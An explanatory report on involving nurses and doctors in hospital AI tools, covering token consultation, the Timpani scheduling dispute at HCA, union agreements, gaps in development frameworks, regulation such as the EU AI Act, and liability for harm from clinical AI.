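Teams have found ways to make it easier to disagree with a superior. The Dresden researchers interviewed nurses separately from doctors, and Delphi panels keep answers anonymous. In separate sessions, though, neither group hears the other's reasons. When the groups want different things, as the Dresden doctors and nurses did for the same screen, the developers have to reconcile their wishes and end up with more power than either group.

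A simple rule is to let the people who must act on a feature decide how it works. Nurses answer the ward alert, so they would choose how it reaches them, and the intensive care doctors would decide what information they need when a nurse phones. Staff who share a task can still disagree. If they disagree about facts, the team can check the data. If they disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more case, someone with authority over the ward needs to decide, and the team should record who did.

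### Consultation for show

Some critics cited by Rambach and colleagues also take the cynical view that organisers use participation to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. The usual labels, user-centred design and participatory design, don't rule this out. Participatory design comes from a democratic tradition in which people help to decide about technology that affects their work. In user-centred design, users inform and influence how a product takes shape, so a hospital that promises it to nurses has not promised that they will help to make the decisions.

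It is hard to measure how common token consultation is. Rambach and colleagues planned to grade the degree of participation in each project, but dropped the item because the papers either did not report it or would have required too much interpretation.

A hospital can check in an afternoon whether clinicians had a chance to influence the main decisions in its own AI projects, by comparing the dates of those decisions with the dates of meetings. If a ward team held six meetings with nurses, but its records show that it fixed the outcome to predict and the alert threshold before the first one, the nurses could have changed only details such as the wording or the ringtone.

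Being honest with clinicians about what they can't change also helps later projects. If the vendor or the budget has already determined the threshold, the team can tell the nurses so and ask only about what is still undecided. Nurses who give up days off to discuss a threshold that nobody intends to change are unlikely to volunteer again.

### Tools the hospital bought

Most hospitals buy their AI tools or receive them with their record software, so their clinicians had no chance to choose the outcome, the data or the variables. Wells and Park (2026) describe this from the nurses' side in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift, which she is working only because nobody she asked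 could override the scheduling software.

Wells and Park examine three products in depth: Timpani, which schedules nurses; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and charting tools from Epic, a medical records software company. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

Timpani is nurse-scheduling software that HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed with Palantir. It is not a clinical decision support system, because it gives no advice about patients, but it helps to determine whether enough experienced nurses are on duty to answer alerts. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports nurses' complaints that it had given them six shifts in a row. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a summary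 of reporting by Wired, Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, requested 50 particular shifts over four months, and the software assigned different ones more than half the time. On some recent shifts, all four of Retzloff's colleagues were junior, and Retzloff delayed care for the sickest patients to help these colleagues with milder cases.

HCA replies that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions. According to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙* (2026), a Chinese news summary, it also says that the tool has saved nursing managers a great deal of time and can't be judged by the opinions of 16 union members. The objection to the sample size is fair. Wells and Park held focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60, all members of one union, National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences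 are. Retzloff's count also lacks a comparison with human schedulers, who turn down requests too.

HCA has the schedules of more than 130 hospitals that use Timpani, so it could settle much of this by publishing how often the software grants nurses' requests and how often managers change its proposals. If managers almost never change them, the claim that people make the final decision means little in practice.

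Both accounts may also be true, since the managers who use Timpani may save hours while the nurses it schedules spend longer trying to swap shifts. A developer who consulted only the tool's users would hear from the managers but not the nurses, so a team should ask who is affected by a tool's output as well as who operates it.

Clinicians can still influence three stages of a purchased tool, and the decision to stop using it. The table shows how this applies to a purchased version of the ward warning.

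| Stage | What clinicians can do | What depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Test it silently on the hospital's own patients, and advise against buying it | Whether it allows a trial and discloses how it trained the model |
| Settings | Choose the threshold, the recipient and how long to silence repeat alerts | Which of these the hospital can change |
| Monitoring | Report missed cases and false alarms, and compare wards | Whether it fixes faults, and when it replaces the model |
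| Withdrawal | Give the hospital evidence for switching it off | The length of the contract, and whether the tool is part of a larger package |

The updated Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could overwhelm a ward with alerts or miss many patients.

Staff often have little control over what the software shows. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Sixty percent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union opposes many of these tools, so the nurses who answered may have been more critical than most.

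Letting nurses overwrite a score might not be an improvement, because the hospital would lose its record of what the model predicted. A better design might show the doctor the nurse's assessment next to the score. The hospital could then check which was right more often, and for which patients.

Vendors have reasons to keep control of their models. If each of 130 hospitals altered a model in its own way, the vendor would have 130 versions to test and repair. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals find it hard to identify faults inside an opaque system, so they generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring. Yet nurses may be the first to see a fault, for example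 when alerts start arriving for patients who are plainly well. A contract should therefore name someone at the vendor who must answer nurses' reports, and set a deadline for the answer.

### Bargaining for a say

Nurses' organisations disagree about how far to accept AI. Goettl sees promise in sepsis warnings. If a patient's heart rate rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours, a simple alarm may sound only at 125, but a model could detect the trend earlier and combine it with the nurse's notes and the patient's history. The American Nurses Association wants nurses to have the final say in all care decisions and considers opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability, according to HIT Consultant. The association also plans a "Nursing AI Playbook" with practical advice.

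National Nurses United is more hostile to AI than the many unions that ask for workers to be involved in introducing it but don't reject the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. Cathy Kennedy, one of the union's presidents, traces its opposition to earlier algorithmic tools that were supposed to relieve nursing shortages. Wells and Park dispute that there is a shortage and blame understaffing on cost-cutting. If they are right, a scheduling tool designed with staff could make a rota fairer but couldn't add nurses to it. For that, staff would need a say in the budget, which design workshops don't give them.

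A collective agreement can give staff a firmer position than an invitation to a workshop, because they can hold their employer to a contract, while a project manager can stop arranging meetings. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement that Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, reached with the Alliance of Health Care Unions to bring workers' input into decisions about AI.

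An agreement doesn't guarantee that staff will be satisfied with the tools. In July 2026, call centre nurses at Kaiser said that surveillance software and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). The agreement may not have covered those nurses or tools, so their complaints don't show that it failed.

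Reports about HCA show a similar contrast. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review on 7 October 2026, described workers at Kaiser, HCA and the Mayo Clinic as shaping AI investments and the design of tools. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026), published there a day earlier, reported complaints at several HCA locations that the tool, Timpani, ignored shift preferences. The workers who help shape tools may not be the ones who complained. Health systems could show that staff have influence by publishing a list of the tools that staff changed, delayed or stopped.

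### Gaps in published guidance

Teams with the time and will to involve clinicians still need to know how. Evans and colleagues looked for frameworks, meaning documents with structured advice on building, testing, reporting or appraising decision support based on patient data. They searched up to September 2024, screened 165 publications and kept 32. Fifteen covered how to do the work, 12 how to report it and five how to judge it.

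Nine of the 32 frameworks contain no recommendations about clinicians, and five of those nine are reporting guidelines. The other 23 mostly treat clinicians as users, for example in recommendations for training or questions about whether the output is easy to interpret. The table shows where the frameworks treat clinicians as experts.

| Stage | Advice on using clinicians' expertise |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Four frameworks recommend consulting them, for example on the clinical need, the target patients or the statistical goal |
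| Preparing the data | None |
| Building the model | Two suggest that they help to choose or exclude variables, and another that they explain the consequences of the model's outputs |
| Validating the model | Two mention that panels of clinicians have probably set the reference answers |
| Designing the software | The UK health department recommends that they work with technical experts on design, testing and approval |
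| Testing in simulation | Two suggest that they check predictions and explanations for errors |
| Testing in care | One suggests that they explain the clinical setting of the trial |
| Introducing the tool | One gives a general endorsement |
| Monitoring after launch | None |

The two empty stages, data preparation and monitoring after launch, have different explanations. Nine frameworks give advice on preparing data, but none suggests asking clinicians. Even so, clinicians helped judge the data in about half of the projects in Rambach's review. Only three frameworks cover monitoring at all.

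Evans and colleagues suggest ways to fill both gaps. Clinicians could check the lists of diagnosis codes, explain how hospitals differ in treating and recording a condition, and judge whether a dataset resembles their own patients. After launch, they could report concerns through a button in the tool. Evans and colleagues warn that this would add another reporting system to those staff already use, and that it only helps if the software provider acts on the reports.

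Omissions from reporting guidelines may be the biggest obstacle to involvement. These guidelines list what a paper should contain, but researchers often treat them as instructions for the research itself. Of the nine with a formal checklist, four cover clinicians as users and none covers them as experts. A team could therefore complete every item without recording who chose the variables. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early tests in real care, covers users in the most detail. Researchers following it should describe the clinicians who took part, evaluate how easy the tool was to use, and report how often clinicians agreed with it or changed their minds because of it.

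The review covers only general frameworks in English. Guidance for particular specialties may well include more about clinicians, because its writers can name the specialists. General frameworks usually refer only to "health professionals" or "relevant" experts, so a team can decide that one consultant is enough.

### What regulators ask for

Most official documents that recommend involving clinicians are only advice, though their wording sounds stronger. The binding rules cover other things, such as how staff oversee a tool.

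| Document | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Good Machine Learning Practice principles (regulators in the US, Canada and the UK, 2021) | Advice | Expertise from several disciplines throughout the product's life, and attention to how well the person and the AI perform together |
| UK health department's guide to digital health technologies (2021) | Advice | Clinicians and technical experts working together, and a statement of which professionals will operate the tool |
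| Evidence standards from NICE, which advises England's health service (2022) | Advice | Evidence that relevant professionals were involved in the tool or support it, and find it useful |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, with duties that start at different dates | High-risk systems that people can effectively oversee |
| US rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms | Binding | Reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discriminatory harm |
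| US rule on electronic health record software | Binding on developers of certified software | Certain information for users about the AI in it |

Evans and colleagues write that the FDA requires clinical expertise throughout, but the 2021 documents they cite are a set of guiding principles and an action plan. A company that ignored this advice would not break the law, though it might find it harder to get FDA approval. The UK health department gives the best practical reason for following such advice, warning of having "to retrofit necessary clinical input on quality and safety too late" in development.

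Under the NICE standard, developers should show either that relevant professionals took part in design, development or testing, or that such professionals support the tool's deployment. A company could therefore meet the standard by building a tool without any clinicians, demonstrating it to a few and collecting their endorsements. NICE also recommends that relevant professionals check how the tool represents clinical processes, which is more demanding because they have to examine its content.

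The EU AI Act goes further on oversight. It classes AI in medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk, along with systems for emergency patient triage. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

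The Act provides for informing workers, but it does not oblige developers to involve clinicians in design. It lists stakeholders' participation in design among the subjects for voluntary codes of conduct. It also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even the AI-trained doctors in Qazi's trial did worse when the advice contained errors.

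The Act came into force in August 2024. Its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as emergency triage and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should therefore check which date applies to a tool before relying on the Act in a contract.

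The two US rules in the table come from the Biden administration, and the American Medical Association (AMA) describes both. The discrimination rule requires doctors to look for harms from algorithms that they may not have chosen and can't inspect. The record-software rule could help them see how a tool works, but in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the rule's AI information requirements.

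The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, which leaves out some clinical decision support, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026). A scheduling tool like Timpani probably falls outside the agency's rules too, although it can affect every patient on a ward.

### Who is liable for harm

Uncertainty about liability gives clinicians another reason to avoid AI projects. On 29 October 2026, the AMA, the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. The AMA argues that doctors can't be the safeguard against every harmful error when they have no control over much of a tool's development and introduction (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

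In November the AMA called for laws that protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, Bettelheim reports. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants it to be responsible for harmful errors that result. The AMA gives the example of a tool that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check.

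Contracts can put the risk on doctors rather than developers. An Alabama case over a patient's death involved a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The software developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses. In these clauses, one party agrees to cover another's losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a vendor's mistake.

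The Alabama case poses a problem for organisations that demand that clinicians have the final say. Final authority lets a nurse overrule a bad recommendation, but it also lets the vendor argue that the nurse is to blame for following one. Nurses need that authority, along with the information and time to use it and a contract that doesn't treat their signature as proof that the tool was sound.

Opinion is divided on who should be liable when health AI causes harm. Guidance from the US Federation of State Medical Boards heavily emphasized doctors' responsibility, which surprised the Harvard health law professor Glenn Cohen, Law360 reports. Cohen suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly. He also pointed to developers, but acknowledged obstacles to suing them. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that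 US courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

Doctors may also face malpractice claims for ignoring AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care, which courts use to judge whether treatment was reasonable, may come to include using AI. A doctor could then be at fault for rejecting correct AI advice as well as for following wrong advice.

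The AMA represents doctors, and the protection it seeks could give them less reason to question a tool, depending on what counts as using the tool "as intended". If the instructions tell doctors to check every recommendation against their own judgement, a doctor who accepts a wrong one without checking has not used the tool as intended and may lose the protection. If the instructions don't mention checking, the protection would cover doctors who accept recommendations uncritically.

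Clinicians who help to build a tool are in a less familiar legal position than those who only use one. Suppose a nurse on the ward team argued for the 10% alert threshold, and a patient with an estimated risk of 8% later dies without triggering an alert. The nurse uses the tool and also, in a small way, helped to make it. The team recorded its reasons for choosing 10% over 5% and 20%, and that record could help the hospital to defend the decision or help the family's lawyer to attack it. A hospital that wants nurses to speak freely about thresholds could state in writing, before the first meeting, that it is responsible for design decisions and that its insurance covers the staff who advise on them.
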